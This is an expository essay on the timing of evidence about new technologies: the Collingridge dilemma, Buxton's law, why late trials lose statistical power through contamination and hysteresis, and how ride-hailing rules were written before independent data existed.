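# Gathering evidence on a new technology before habits and rules settle

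## What is the claim that evidence must be gathered early?

Researchers cannot study what a technology does to its users until it has users. If they start very late, nearly everyone has it and there is hardly anyone left to compare the users with. Meanwhile, governments, hospitals and companies make decisions about the technology, with or without the research. Sociologists of technology and health economists have both written about this timing problem, which arises with technologies as different as heart transplants, ride-hailing and generative AI.

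People who argue for early evidence are usually making three claims at once:

1. Researchers can learn some facts about a technology's effects only while it is spreading, or can learn them far more cheaply then.
2. Patterns of use harden. After a while people, firms and laws have arranged themselves around the technology, and changing it becomes expensive.
3. Policymakers want answers on their own timetable. If the research is not ready, they decide anyway, with whatever they have.

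The argument needs all three claims. If habits never hardened, people could act on a late finding as easily as an early one. A slow study would do no harm if policymakers always waited for researchers. Together the claims imply an evidence window, a period in which a technology has enough users to study but its use and its rules have not yet settled.

In the 1970s the ulcer drug cimetidine began to replace some stomach surgery, and the economists Tony Culyer and Alan Maynard tried to work out which cost less. Maynard later listed the faults of their study, starting with its timing, in a chapter of Teeling Smith's *Measuring the Social Benefits* (1983), a collection on the economics of medicines. They had done the work after the drug came in, without economic data from the clinical trials. They had no figures for visits to family doctors, so they left those costs out for both drug and surgery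 and assumed that the omissions cancelled out. The figures could have been collected afterwards, but that would have cost more than the two economists could spend.

Buyers did not wait for such studies either. *When and how to assess fast-changing technologies* (Mowatt, Bower and colleagues, 1997), a review for Britain's National Health Service, cites several writers who complained that by the time an assessment came out, hospitals had already chosen on the basis of personal experience or finances.

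McGregor disagreed in 1994, arguing that doctors have to use a technology fairly widely before anyone can assess it, since they go on refining it for years after it first works. Mowatt and colleagues reply that harmful treatments would spread in the meantime, and that by then a good trial would be much harder to run. McGregor still has a point, which is why the claim about what researchers can learn includes the word "some". Rare side effects, for example, often show up only after extensive use.

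### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known statement of the problem comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. The Collingridge dilemma combines a problem of information with a problem of power. Early in a technology's life, a government could still steer it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are clear, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

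Over time, a technology becomes entrenched as habits, investments, interests and laws together make it costly to change. Some of the causes are physical. Collingridge studied nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and system-built tower blocks, which take years to plan, come in very large units and depend on specialised infrastructure. If the decision to build them turns out to be a mistake, the cost of correcting it, which he called the control cost, is enormous. Other causes are social. Firms compete to perfect the existing design and stop looking for another one, and the experts who know most about it tend to work on commission for organisations that have already bought it.

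He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Energy planners forecast generous growth in demand, because running short looks worse to them than building too much. They build, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply by using more, and the forecast comes true. This affects evidence as well as control, because a researcher who measures consumption at that stage will find figures that seem to justify the decision to build, although that decision helped produce them.

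If Collingridge's dilemma holds strictly, early research cannot help, because the power to act is gone by the time the information arrives. The case for early evidence needs a looser version, in which people have both some information and some power to act for a while, and good research can lengthen that period by providing information sooner. Kiran, a critic of Collingridge whom Genus and Stirling discuss, similarly objects that the split between an early and a late stage is too simple, and that people can work out a good deal in the middle of a technology's development.

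The historical record favours the looser version. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, industrial democracies have repeatedly brought harmful technologies under control after they were already in use. For example, they cut pollution from cars after millions of dirty ones were on the road. It helped regulators in such cases that chemists already understood the pollutants, even when the machine was new. Even nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the clearest example of his dilemma, has killed far fewer people than its critics feared in the 1970s. The article credits this to layers of safety equipment and to the small number of technically competent operators, who could control a risk that nobody could calculate well.

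The same article also identifies where control has gone badly, including technologies whose risks depend on how people respond to them and technologies that are diffuse and hard to define. This description fits a social media feed much better than a smokestack. Regulators can't look up social effects in a reference table, so someone has to observe the users. Catching up late also succeeds only if the damage can be undone. The claim that evidence must be gathered early is therefore probably strongest for social effects, and rather weak for a new source of a familiar poison.

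### Buxton's law

Health economists have a shorter version of this claim, that it is "always too early [to evaluate] until suddenly, unfortunately, it's too late". Blencowe and Blazeby (2016), in *Beyond Buxton*, give this wording, attribute it to the economist Martin Buxton and date it to 1987. Drummond and Banta (2009), in *Health technology assessment in the United Kingdom*, connect the remark with Buxton's evaluation of heart transplants. They also list his 1987 chapter on the problems of appraising new health technology, which uses heart transplants as its case. The remark is most likely to have first appeared in print there.

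The transplant study needed nearly every basic tool of this kind of research but could not have all of them. In October 1981 the British health department funded Buxton's university, Brunel, and Cambridge to carry out a three-year study of the programmes at Harefield and Papworth hospitals. The researchers wanted to know how much longer, and how much better, patients lived with a new heart. To find out, they needed the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same patients without the transplant. Because nobody can observe a counterfactual, researchers use a control group, people without the technology whose outcomes stand in for it.

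The most reliable way to get a control group is a randomised trial. In one, the hospitals would have taken every patient they judged suitable and let chance decide who received a heart and who stayed on ordinary medical treatment. Given enough patients, chance balances the two groups, even on differences nobody thought to measure, so a large gap in survival afterwards would be due to the operation. But the hospitals had started doing transplants without a trial. As Buxton explained in his chapter of Teeling Smith's collection, they had no formal control group, and his team had to look for substitutes among the patients it could reach.

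The best substitute was the waiting list, made up of patients whom the hospitals had accepted but who had no heart yet. If donor hearts had become available more or less at random, the patients who got one would have been similar to those who did not. The waiting list would then have provided a natural experiment, a comparison that arises from an event researchers did not arrange. Buxton doubted this for two reasons. Patients had to survive until a suitable heart appeared, so some of the sickest died waiting, and their deaths made the operation look better than it was. Surgeons might also give the next heart to the sickest patient still eligible, which would make the operation look worse than it was, and Buxton could not assume that the two errors cancelled out.

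The team could still take a baseline, a measurement made before the technology arrives. Here the baseline was the patient's quality of life before surgery, and the team had to measure it quickly because nobody could do so afterward.

The researchers also had to hurry because a decision on heart transplants could come before the study ended. A study of a new technology has limited time before most people have the technology or have made up their minds about it, and limited time before someone with authority decides. For heart transplants, the time until a decision was much shorter. The study was to last until late 1984, but at the outset Papworth had assured funding only to the end of 1982, and Harefield only to March 1983. Adoption was slow by comparison, at an expected 15 to 20 transplants a year in each hospital. The researchers concluded that they had no time to design their own questionnaire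 and should use an existing one if they possibly could, so the deadline affected what they measured as well as when.

The money lasted. According to Hansard (1986), the record of debates in the British Parliament, the evaluation came out in April 1985, and the two programmes received £1.6 million for 1985–86. The health department used the study when it considered whether to expand them. So in the case behind Buxton's law, the evidence came early enough to matter. The main loss was the chance to make a randomised comparison, which was gone before the researchers began.

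With keyhole gallbladder surgery, adoption was the first thing to limit the time for gathering evidence. Enthusiastic surgeons and press coverage spread the operation quickly, and Mowatt and colleagues report that doctors abandoned one proposed trial against open surgery because they already preferred one of the treatments and felt obliged to offer it. The reviewers think that tighter regulation might have slowed the spread enough for a large trial. If so, the time limits on research are not independent, because a rule that slows adoption can give researchers more time.

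This case also helps explain the word "suddenly" in Buxton's remark. Surgeons get better at a new operation with practice, so a trial that starts too soon measures their inexperience. Yet it is usually clear only in hindsight when they had practised enough, and by then many of them no longer want to leave a patient's treatment to chance. The moment for a fair trial may therefore pass unnoticed. Chalmers concluded in 1975 that doctors should randomise from the very first patient. Once the operation is routine, interest in paying for more research also fades, which is why *A method for addressing research gaps in HTA*, a 2010 paper on robotic surgery, calls early adoption a "research killer".

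Buxton's law is still cited. A 2025 commentary, *NICE's early value assessment*, applies it to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, the body that advises England's health service on treatments. *Early health technology assessment* (2025) describes a pilot, begun in 2022, in which the institute conditionally recommends promising technologies and sets out the evidence that is still missing. The commentary adds a word to the law, so that it is always too early for *rigorous* evaluation. This version is more defensible than the usual one, because it is seldom too early for a quick, imprecise study. Barbara Stocking, who studied how medical innovations spread, argued in 1988 for doing such studies when leading clinicians have become interested in a technique but have not yet committed themselves.

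### Claims that sound similar

People often mistake the case for early evidence for a case for early restraint. Adam Thierer, a critic of precautionary regulation, comes close to this in a 2018 post on the blog Technology Liberation Front. He treats the Collingridge dilemma as a restatement of the "pacing problem" with an added solution, which is to control technologies while they are young. This combines several ideas that a reader can accept or reject separately.

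The precautionary principle, which Thierer defines as the belief that society should curtail or disallow innovations until their developers can prove them harmless, is a rule about what to do when evidence is missing. The claim that evidence must be gathered early is about when to collect it. The two conflict when the principle leads to a strict ban, because researchers cannot study the social effects of something that nobody may use. Thierer objects to laws aimed at hypothetical harms, and someone with that objection has a good reason to want real measurements as soon as possible.

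The pacing problem is the complaint that law lags behind technology. Thierer takes his description of it from Larry Downes, who wrote in 2009 that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Downes was mostly cheerful about this. A legislature could end the lag by passing laws faster and still know nothing about the effects of what it was regulating. Faster rule-making would make the evidence problem worse, because researchers want rule-making to slow down so that they have more time to study those effects.

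A separate view is that early regulation is best. Thierer quotes one legal scholar who favours "early regulatory interventions" and another writer who would regulate artificial intelligence "early and often". Early evidence may support them, but it may also show that the feared harm is small, or that a rule would do more damage than the thing it regulates. The claim that evidence must be gathered early does not settle whether to act on thin evidence or to wait and risk acting too late, a question often called the evidence dilemma.

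Collingridge did not recommend early restriction either. According to Genus and Stirling, he wanted decisions taken in small steps that people could easily reverse, and he owed much of this to Charles Lindblom, the theorist of incremental policy who made the phrase "muddling through" respectable. Thierer ends his post by predicting that society will muddle through, so his view is closer to Collingridge's than the post suggests.

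So it is consistent to oppose bans, to be relaxed about slow legislatures and to prefer light rules that come late, and still to pay for a baseline survey this year. Gathering evidence early does require spending money on studying technologies that may change before the results are in. Mowatt and colleagues raise this worry about fast-moving treatments. Banta and Andreasen pointed out in 1990 that if a study comes too soon, people may also have forgotten its results by the time anyone needs them.

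## What becomes harder to learn as a technology spreads?

Buxton's team had trouble finding a control group for a few dozen transplant patients a year. Researchers who study a technology that most people take up have a worse problem, because their control group shrinks every month. They can calculate part of the loss in advance. A bigger sample can't make up for other losses, such as a measurement that nobody took before the technology arrived. A few facts get easier to learn with time, mainly about rare or slow harms.

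### Shrinking control groups

Suppose researchers want to know how a new app affects its users. They randomly assign people to two groups and give the app to only one. If they do this early, almost nobody in the control group has the app, so the difference between the groups is its full effect. If they wait, many people in the control group will have downloaded it themselves, a problem trial researchers call contamination.

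If everyone in the treated group uses the app and a share *q* of the control group does too, the difference between the groups falls to (1 − *q*) times the true effect. If half of the control group uses the app, a true effect of 10 points appears as a 5-point difference.

Researchers need four times as many people to detect an effect half as large, because chance differences between two group averages shrink only with the square root of the number of people. In general, if the effect shrinks by a fraction *q*, they need 1/(1 − *q*)² times as many.

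Social scientists usually count an effect of 0.2 standard deviations as small. (The standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another.) Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. To detect an effect of 0.2, each group then needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2², or about 392 people, where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. If half of the control group already uses the app, each group needs about 1,570 people, and if 80% does, about 9,800.

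*Power Calculations 101*, a World Bank blog post by the economist David McKenzie, expresses the same rule in terms of the gap in use between the two groups. A gap of 50 percentage points multiplies the required sample by 4, a gap of 25 points by 16 and a gap of 10 points by 100. McKenzie was worried about people in the treated group who turn down the offer. In some microfinance trials, only 5–10% of people wanted the loan. A trial can therefore also come too early, before enough people want the technology. One of McKenzie's remedies is to let anyone apply and then draw lots among the applicants. This works well while places are scarce, but once a technology is on general sale, applicants who lose the lottery can buy it.

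The PSA test, a blood test for signs of prostate cancer, spread quickly among American men in the early 1990s. The PLCO trial assigned more than 76,000 men to either annual screening or their usual care. Shoag, Nyame and colleagues (2020), in *Reconsidering the Trade-offs of Prostate Cancer Screening*, report that nearly 90% of the men in the usual-care group had taken the test. They conclude that this contamination made the trial useless for comparing screening with no screening.

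The results looked disappointing for the test. *Prostate Cancer Screening in Contemporary Era*, a review, reports 5.5 deaths from prostate cancer per 10,000 men a year in the screened group and 5.9 in the control group. The screened group's rate was 7% lower, with a margin of error from 19% lower to 8% higher.

If researchers know *q*, they can correct for contamination by dividing the result by (1 − *q*). According to the review, more than 80% of the control men were tested. With *q* at 0.8, the 7% fall becomes 35%. But the researchers have to divide the margin of error too, and it then runs from a 95% fall in deaths to a 40% rise. The correction removes the bias but doesn't recover the lost information. It is also crude, because it treats a man who took one test as if he had been screened every year. The review reports that modellers who handled this more carefully found that, with less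 contamination, the trial would have been consistent with a fall of 27–32%.

Many readers took the original result at face value. Shoag and colleagues quote a prevailing opinion that the two big trials of PSA screening showed "equivocal or no benefit", and they think such misreadings helped discourage doctors from using the test. Some evidence suggests that more men have since been diagnosed with cancer that had already spread. A badly diluted trial tends to produce a null result whether or not the technology has an effect, and people easily mistake that result for proof that it has none.

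Contamination is usually milder where people can't easily get the treatment on their own. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, which covers trials of complex treatments in mental health, found that a median of 13% of the control group received the treatment, with the middle half of trials between 5% and 33%. By the rule above, 13% adds about a third to the sample a trial needs, and 33% more than doubles it. Researchers can plan for that, but only 23 of the review's 234 articles reported how many control patients had received the treatment, so most readers of such trials have no value of *q* for the formula.

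The formula also assumes that the average effect is the same for people who adopt early and people who hold out. McKenzie examined this assumption in a later World Bank post, *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*, after a financial education experiment in which 0.8% of people took up the offer. (At that rate, the simple rule multiplies the required sample by more than 15,000.) If the people who would gain most adopt first, an early trial loses much less power than the rule predicts. In McKenzie's example, a trial with 50% take-up has a 65% chance of detecting the effect if take-up is unrelated to how much people would gain, and a 90% chance if exactly the people who would gain most take up the offer.

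In a late trial, the same sorting makes the effect harder to detect. Suppose half the population gains 0.3 standard deviations from the app and the other half gains 0.1, for an average of 0.2. If everyone who would gain 0.3 has already downloaded it, the only people in the control group without the app are those who would gain 0.1. The measured difference is then 0.05, half of what the formula gives, and each group needs about 6,280 people instead of 1,570. Sorting can also go the other way. McKenzie points out that badly managed firms may not know they are badly managed, so the firms that would gain most from training may be the last to sign up.

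Researchers can avoid contamination by recruiting only people who don't use the technology or who agree to give it up, but then the control group is made up of unusual people. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, think it is essentially impossible to find non-users of social media who resemble the general population. More than 80% of people in northern Europe use it. The rest probably differ from their neighbours in age, health, wealth or temperament, so an experiment on them mostly shows what social media does to people like them.

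### Staggered rollouts

When researchers cannot run a trial, they often rely on a staggered rollout, in which a technology reaches some people or places before others. They compare those who have it with those who don't yet, so they need plenty of both. If a share *a* has adopted, the variation they can use is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*). That product is 0.25 when half have adopted and 0.09 when 10% or 90% have, so a study at either of those points needs nearly three times the sample of a study at the halfway mark for the same precision.

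Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve. In the standard version, the logistic curve, adoption spreads through contact between users and non-users, so its speed is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of people who have adopted. The variation in who has adopted is also proportional to *a*(1 − *a*), so it peaks when adoption is fastest.

If a technology spreads from 10% to 90% of the population in four years along a logistic curve, the ratio of users to non-users triples every year. The table shows this growth alongside the cost of the randomised trial described above, assuming an effect of 0.2 standard deviations and a control group that adopts at the same rate as everyone else.

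| Years after reaching 10% | Share using it | Variation between users and non-users, as % of its peak | People per group in a randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 36% | 480 |
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 700 |
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 1,570 |
| 3 | 75% | 75% | 6,280 |
| 4 | 90% | 36% | 39,200 |
| 5 | 96% | 14% | 308,000 |

Variation stays above half its peak while adoption is between about 15% and 85%, which takes 3.2 years. Researchers can therefore use this method too early as well as too late, and in the first months they will find too few users to study. A trial can begin immediately if researchers can hand out the technology themselves and people want it. It costs least at the start and steadily more over time. Faster adoption shortens all these periods proportionally. If the technology went from 10% to 90% in one year, variation would stay above half its peak for less than ten months, which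 is less time than many grant applications take.

Early adopters differ from late ones, so variation in adoption is not enough to isolate a technology's effect. Researchers look for rollouts whose order had little to do with the outcome and compare how outcomes changed in each place. Comparing changes, which economists call difference-in-differences, cancels out fixed differences between places.

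Researchers can study a staggered rollout by comparing places that have a technology with places that don't have it yet, but they lose that comparison once every place has it, however large the sample. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021), a paper on the statistics of staggered rollouts, shows this with two units and three periods, which we can treat as towns and years. Town A gets a new service in year 2 and town B gets it in year 3. In year 2, researchers can subtract the change in B from the change in A to learn what the service did in A. By year 3 both towns have it, so neither can show what A would have looked like without it, and researchers cannot learn its effect in A's second year with the service.

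Once every town has a new service, none is left to show what would have happened without it, but statistical software will still produce an estimate of the effect. Suppose town A gets the service in year 2 and town B gets it in year 3. The service raises the outcome in A by 2 in its first year and by 5 in its second, and raises it in B by 4 in its first year. One common regression treats the first-year effects in the two towns as equal, and it estimates A's second-year effect as 3 instead of 5. Another common regression summarizes the whole rollout in a single figure, 1.5, which is smaller than any of the actual effects. This happens because the regression uses A as a control for B in year 3, although A already has the service and its effect there is still growing. Econometricians call this a "forbidden comparison".

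In general, if every place eventually gets a technology, the time between the first and last arrivals limits how long after arrival researchers can measure its effects. If it reaches the first town in 2020 and the last in 2024, they can estimate its effects in the year it arrives and the next three years. More towns or more years of data would not extend that period unless researchers assume that the effects are alike across towns. They can still learn some differences, such as whether the technology ended up affecting A more than B. A place that never adopts the technology would remove the limit, though people would want to know why it didn't.

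### Missing baselines

Difference-in-differences requires measurements from before the technology arrived. Without them, researchers can compare only how towns look now, and they cannot separate the technology's effects from differences that already existed. They need several of these earlier measurements to check whether the towns were moving in parallel, since the method depends on that.

A baseline also reduces the number of people a randomised trial needs. If people's scores before and after the trial have a correlation of *r*, researchers who adjust for the earlier scores need only (1 − *r*²) times the sample. With a correlation of 0.7, the trial with 392 people per group would need about 200 per group.

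How much researchers lose by starting late depends on whether somebody was already keeping records for another reason. Governments register deaths and tax incomes, so researchers can usually reconstruct a baseline for mortality or earnings years later. But there are few routine records of how well people concentrate, whom they trust or how they spend their evenings. Researchers can ask people to remember, but someone who has had a smartphone for ten years probably won't remember life before it very accurately.

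### Effects that outlast the technology

When nearly everyone uses a technology, researchers can still take it away from some people and see what happens. These withdrawal studies are common in social media research. They can replace the comparison missed before the technology spread only if removing it reverses the effects of introducing it.

Taking a technology away from people who have used it for years may not reveal how it affected them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of choosing long-time users of the language-learning app Duolingo at random and making them stop for a week. Their fluency would hardly change, but it would be silly to conclude that the app had taught them nothing. Scientists call this hysteresis, meaning that a system's state depends on its history. The same may be true of political opinions, trust in institutions or mental health after years on a platform.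 In a field experiment on X, formerly Twitter, switching the platform's algorithm on affected people who had not been using it, but switching it off did not affect people who had.

Hysteresis, the persistence of an effect after its cause is removed, can shrink a measured effect as much as contamination does. Suppose a technology has shifted people by 0.2 standard deviations over several years, and the shift fades by half in the year after they stop using it. After six weeks, the length of one Facebook deactivation study, about 8% of the shift would have faded. Researchers would need roughly 66,000 people in each group to detect a change that small.

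Studies in which people briefly stop using a technology can also produce misleading results. Smokers who stop for two weeks become irritable and may gain weight, while the health benefits take far longer to appear. Bak-Coleman and colleagues remark that a researcher who relied on short trials would conclude that smoking is a safe way to lose weight and stay calm.

A withdrawal study can still help a person decide whether to take a break from social media, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept, because it shows what happens to people who take one. Such a trial can also help a government that is thinking of restricting a technology already in general use, although the government needs to know the effects over years instead of weeks. Withdrawal studies are less useful for learning what the technology did in the past, or what it will do to people who don't have it yet.

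Some people have always yet to use a technology, because children keep being born. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that "naive" populations are shrinking, but each year a new group of children reaches the age at which they would get a first phone, and researchers could study those who get one at different ages. These children are not entirely unaffected by phones, since their parents, teachers and friends already have them.

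### Spillovers

The influence of friends and parents is a separate problem, because a standard randomised trial gives the right answer only if one person's outcome doesn't depend on whether other people have the technology. Researchers call this kind of effect on other people a spillover.

Spillovers can be much larger than the direct effect. In a US experiment, Facebook let some users announce that they had voted and see how many others had. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, this produced about 60,000 extra votes among the users who saw the feature and another 280,000 through their friends. A simple comparison of users with and without the feature would have missed more than four-fifths of the extra votes.

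Spillovers also make a trial harder to interpret when they affect the control group or the treated group. If researchers take one teenager off social media while all the teenager's friends stay on it, they learn what it is like to be the only one in the class without it. They may learn very little about a class in which nobody has it.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect spillovers, hysteresis and feedback loops to push the results of social media trials towards zero in most cases, so they suspect that many of the null results are artefacts. They are probably right that the nulls prove less than some people have said. But the trials would also give nulls if social media had no effect, so explaining a null this way is not evidence of harm. Researchers can correct for contamination by measuring *q*, but nobody knows what number to divide by to correct for hysteresis or spillovers, and Bak-Coleman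 and colleagues concede that there is no easy correction.

The bias can also go the other way. In a trial of a tool that helps people write better job applications, users may get more jobs than non-users, partly by taking jobs that the non-users would have had. If everyone used the tool, total hiring might not change.

The usual solution is to assign whole communities to have the technology or go without it. In the review of mental health trials, 93 of the 234 articles described designs that assigned groups instead of individuals. People in the same community resemble each other, so each extra person adds less information, and the trial needs more people to be as precise. Statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of people in each community and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between communities. For schools of 200 pupils and a ρ of 0.05,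 the multiplier is about 11. A trial that would have needed 392 pupils per group needs about 4,300 per group, or 22 schools.

In a new app's first year, it is easy to find 44 schools where hardly anyone has it. Ten years later, researchers would have to persuade the pupils at 22 schools, and preferably their parents, to give it up together. That is hard but may be possible. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to trials under way on teenagers' mental health that assign whole groups, and to a field experiment on Reddit that used the site's division into separate communities.

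Early studies can't measure how a technology affects whole communities. When 2% of a school uses an app, it doesn't change school life, because there isn't yet a crowd to join or be left out of. To observe community effects, researchers need some communities where most people use the technology and others where most people don't. The period when both exist starts later than the period for studying individuals, and it ends when the last communities catch up.

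### What becomes easier to learn

Detecting rare harms requires large numbers of users. If a technology harms one person in 100,000, a study of 1,000 users will almost certainly find no cases. Drug safety researchers use the rule of three to interpret such results. If they see no cases among *n* users, they can be 95% confident that the true risk is below about 3/*n*. The rule works because, with a risk *p* for each user, the chance of seeing no cases is about *e*^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is almost exactly 3.

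If a trial of 3,000 people finds no cases of a harm, it rules out a risk above about 1 in 1,000. To rule out a risk of 1 in 100,000, researchers need to follow about 300,000 users and find no cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, says reviewers must also ask how hard anyone looked for the harm, and for how long. A company that never asks its users about a problem will have no recorded cases, however many users it has.

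According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators apply the rule of three to side effects found only after a drug goes on sale. If nobody had the side effect in trials of 3,000 patients, the label may therefore give its frequency as up to 1 in 1,000, even if the real figure is closer to 1 in a million.

How long researchers must wait for enough users depends heavily on the technology. At 20 heart transplants a year each, Harefield and Papworth would together have needed 75 years to reach 3,000 patients. A popular app in a country of 30 million has 300,000 users once 1% of people have it, long before there are too few non-users for a control group. For mass consumer products, then, the need to detect rare harms is often a reason to monitor from the beginning.

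The rule of three works for harms that are very rare without the technology. Harms such as depression and heart attacks have other causes, so some cases will occur whatever the technology does, and researchers again need a control group. If a problem affects 1 person in 1,000 and the technology doubles that risk, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to detect the increase. If 80% of the control group already used the technology, the trial would need about 740,000 in each group. For harms like this, waiting gives researchers more users to study but fewer non-users to compare them with.

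Late researchers also have more time to observe a technology's effects. Men usually begin PSA screening in their fifties, and the median age of death from prostate cancer is 80, so no quick study could have measured the test's effect on survival. The main European trial of PSA screening found that doctors had to screen 570 men to prevent one death within 16 years. Shoag and colleagues project that over 25 years this figure would fall to 385, and the number of extra cancer diagnoses for each death prevented would fall from 18 to 11. The harms of screening, such as impotence after treatment for a cancer that might never have mattered, come much sooner than the benefits, so a study that ends early makes the test look worse than it is.

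The European researchers could use those 16 years because far fewer men in their control group had the test than in the American trial. The American researchers followed their men for 17 years, but most of their control group had been tested, so they learned little from the extra years about what would have happened without screening.

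## What was known about ride-hailing when the rules were written?

In ride-hailing, an app matches passengers with drivers, most of whom use their own cars. The best-known companies are Uber and Lyft, known in American law as transportation network companies. Their services spread through US cities from about 2012. By June 2017, 48 states and the District of Columbia had passed laws on these companies, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Transportation Network Company (TNC) Legislation*, a web page that tracked the bills. By then independent researchers had published very little about how ride-hailing affected traffic, buses or drivers' incomes.

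| Year | Rules | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | British Columbia keeps Uber out of Vancouver; California adopts the first ride-hailing rules | Almost none |
| 2014 | Colorado passes the first state law | Researchers survey passengers in San Francisco (published 2016) |
| 2015 | New York's mayor drops a plan to cap ride-hailing cars | An Uber economist and a Princeton professor release a study of drivers |
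| 2016 | More states pass laws | A team with Uber staff estimates what passengers gain; New York's mayor's office studies congestion |
| 2017 | Texas cancels its cities' rules; the number of states with laws reaches 48 (June) | San Francisco's planners publish the first count of trips there (June); a University of California survey covers seven cities (October) |
| 2018 | New York caps ride-hailing cars | San Francisco's planners estimate the effect on congestion |
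| 2019 | New York sets minimum driver pay; San Francisco's voters approve a tax on rides | A journal publishes the San Francisco congestion study |

### How the companies shaped the law

Uber began as a limousine service, and its cheaper version with private cars reached most cities in 2013. That September, the California Public Utilities Commission adopted rules for the new services. The rules required background checks, vehicle inspections, insurance and regular data reports, but did not limit the number of cars.

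State governments were mostly concerned with safety, insurance and fares, according to *The TNC Regulatory Landscape* (2017), a survey of ride-hailing rules by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, a local planning agency. City governments also cared about congestion, access for disabled people and getting trip data. But some states used preemption, taking away cities' power to regulate ride-hailing. Twenty Texas cities approved their own rules between 2014 and 2016, and the legislature nullified them all in May 2017. Preemption moves decisions away from the officials who most want evidence about traffic.

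Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, describe how Uber entered cities and disregarded the taxi rules, which stayed on the books. Politicians then had to decide what to do about a popular service that was operating anyway, and they ended up with one set of rules for taxis and another for ride-hailing. Political scientists say an industry has captured its regulator when the rules serve the industry, and they usually mean an established industry. Collier, Dubal and Carter call this case "challenger capture" because the newcomer largely got its way.

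Uber often asked its customers and drivers to lobby for it. In July 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to cap the number of ride-hailing cars. Uber added a "De Blasio" option to its New York app that showed 25-minute waits, and the mayor dropped the plan within a week. Local policymakers in Washington, D.C., were "nervous about crossing these companies" and worried about looking hostile to technology, according to Dissent's *When Uber Came to Town*.

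In *The politics of Uber*, Valdez (2022) argues that companies like Uber expand at every opportunity to build the power they need to change the law. If that is right, their speed hurt early research by leaving less time to study cities without ride-hailing and by making legislators decide sooner.

Drivers had much less influence than the company. In their earlier working paper *Labor Platforms and Gig Work* (2017), Collier, Dubal and Carter put this down to drivers being scattered and hard to organise. Unions, lawyers and sometimes Uber itself spoke for them, each with their own interests.

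Still, legislators had some knowledge to draw on. Wyman (2018), in *The Novelty of TNC Regulation*, points out that economists had criticised taxi regulation for decades. Most of the new laws left out the old limits on fares and car numbers and concentrated on safety, roughly as economists had long recommended for taxis ordered in advance. Experience with taxis was a decent guide to insurance and background checks but a poor one to traffic, because nobody had seen so many cars for hire in a city centre. By 2016, ride-hailing cars made 12 times as many trips within San Francisco as taxis did.

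### Who had the data

In the early years, the researchers with the best data mostly worked for Uber or with it. Hall (2026), in *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation*, reviews their findings. (The author, Jonathan D. Hall of the University of Alabama, is not the Jonathan V. Hall who was an economist at Uber.)

In 2016, a team that included Uber staff estimated that passengers in the United States gained about $6.8 billion from Uber in 2015, or $1.60 for every dollar they spent, over and above the fare. Uber raises its prices when demand is high and rounds the increase, so two riders in nearly identical conditions could see different prices. The team compared how many riders accepted the different prices to estimate what rides were worth to them.

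Hall, of Uber, and Alan Krueger, a Princeton economist who had consulted for the company, found that flexible hours were a top reason for driving and that many drivers kept other jobs.

These findings may well be right, but they cover only people who use the app. Uber has no record of bus passengers who arrive late because of the extra cars. Its data are best suited to measuring consumer gains and driver satisfaction, which are also the areas where the company looks good. A city council deciding whether to limit the number of cars also needs to know how they affect people who don't use the app.

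Funding for the research became a public dispute in July 2022, when the Guardian and other news organisations published the Uber Files, a leak of more than 124,000 internal documents from 2013 to 2017. The Guardian reported that Uber had paid prominent academics for research it could use in publicity and lobbying. Payment doesn't make a result false, and Hall and Krueger disclosed their ties to Uber in their paper. The harder problem is that outsiders could not check the work, because Uber decided who saw its records. The Alabama economist Hall, who values research with platform data, calls this dependence "a structural constraint on scientific independence".

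From 2014, ride-hailing companies in California had to report trips, mileage and drivers' hours to the state's Public Utilities Commission. These reports could have been public evidence, but the 2013 rules presumed that they were confidential, according to SFCTA's *Introduction and purpose*, the opening chapter of a later report. In January 2016 the commission fined Uber $7.6 million for failing to meet its reporting requirements. Uber then supplied the missing reports, which the commission kept confidential. San Francisco's city attorney asked for all the companies' reports in June 2017, but the commission declined.

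In 2016 the commission also ordered the companies to submit plans for studying their effect on congestion. SFCTA found no record that any of them did.

The commission reversed the presumption of confidentiality in 2020. Uber and Lyft then asked it to keep large parts of their reports secret, and Lyft appealed repeatedly when it lost. SFCTA received the first public versions in February 2022 and analysed them in *TNCs 2020* (2023). Lyft's reports contained 36% of the required data and gave two totals for completed trips in the state that differed by 49.7 million. Uber's two totals differed by 9.3 million. Eight years after reporting became compulsory, outsiders still could not tell how many rides Californians had taken in a year.

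New York, by contrast, required companies to report trips to its Taxi and Limousine Commission. The data were open, but people still disagreed at first about how ride-hailing affected traffic. In 2016 the mayor's office concluded that ride-hailing had not driven the recent rise in congestion. A year later Bruce Schaller, a transport consultant, used the reported trips and concluded that it was adding traffic. The mayor's office had relied on a projection that the new services would largely replace yellow taxis, an assumption that other people could examine and dispute.

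New York also had enough information to regulate drivers' pay. In 2019 it set a floor that averaged $17.22 an hour after expenses. Hall cites early figures showing that drivers' average earnings rose by about 9% and passengers' waits got shorter. The companies responded by limiting how many drivers could log on, so some people who wanted to drive probably lost the chance to.

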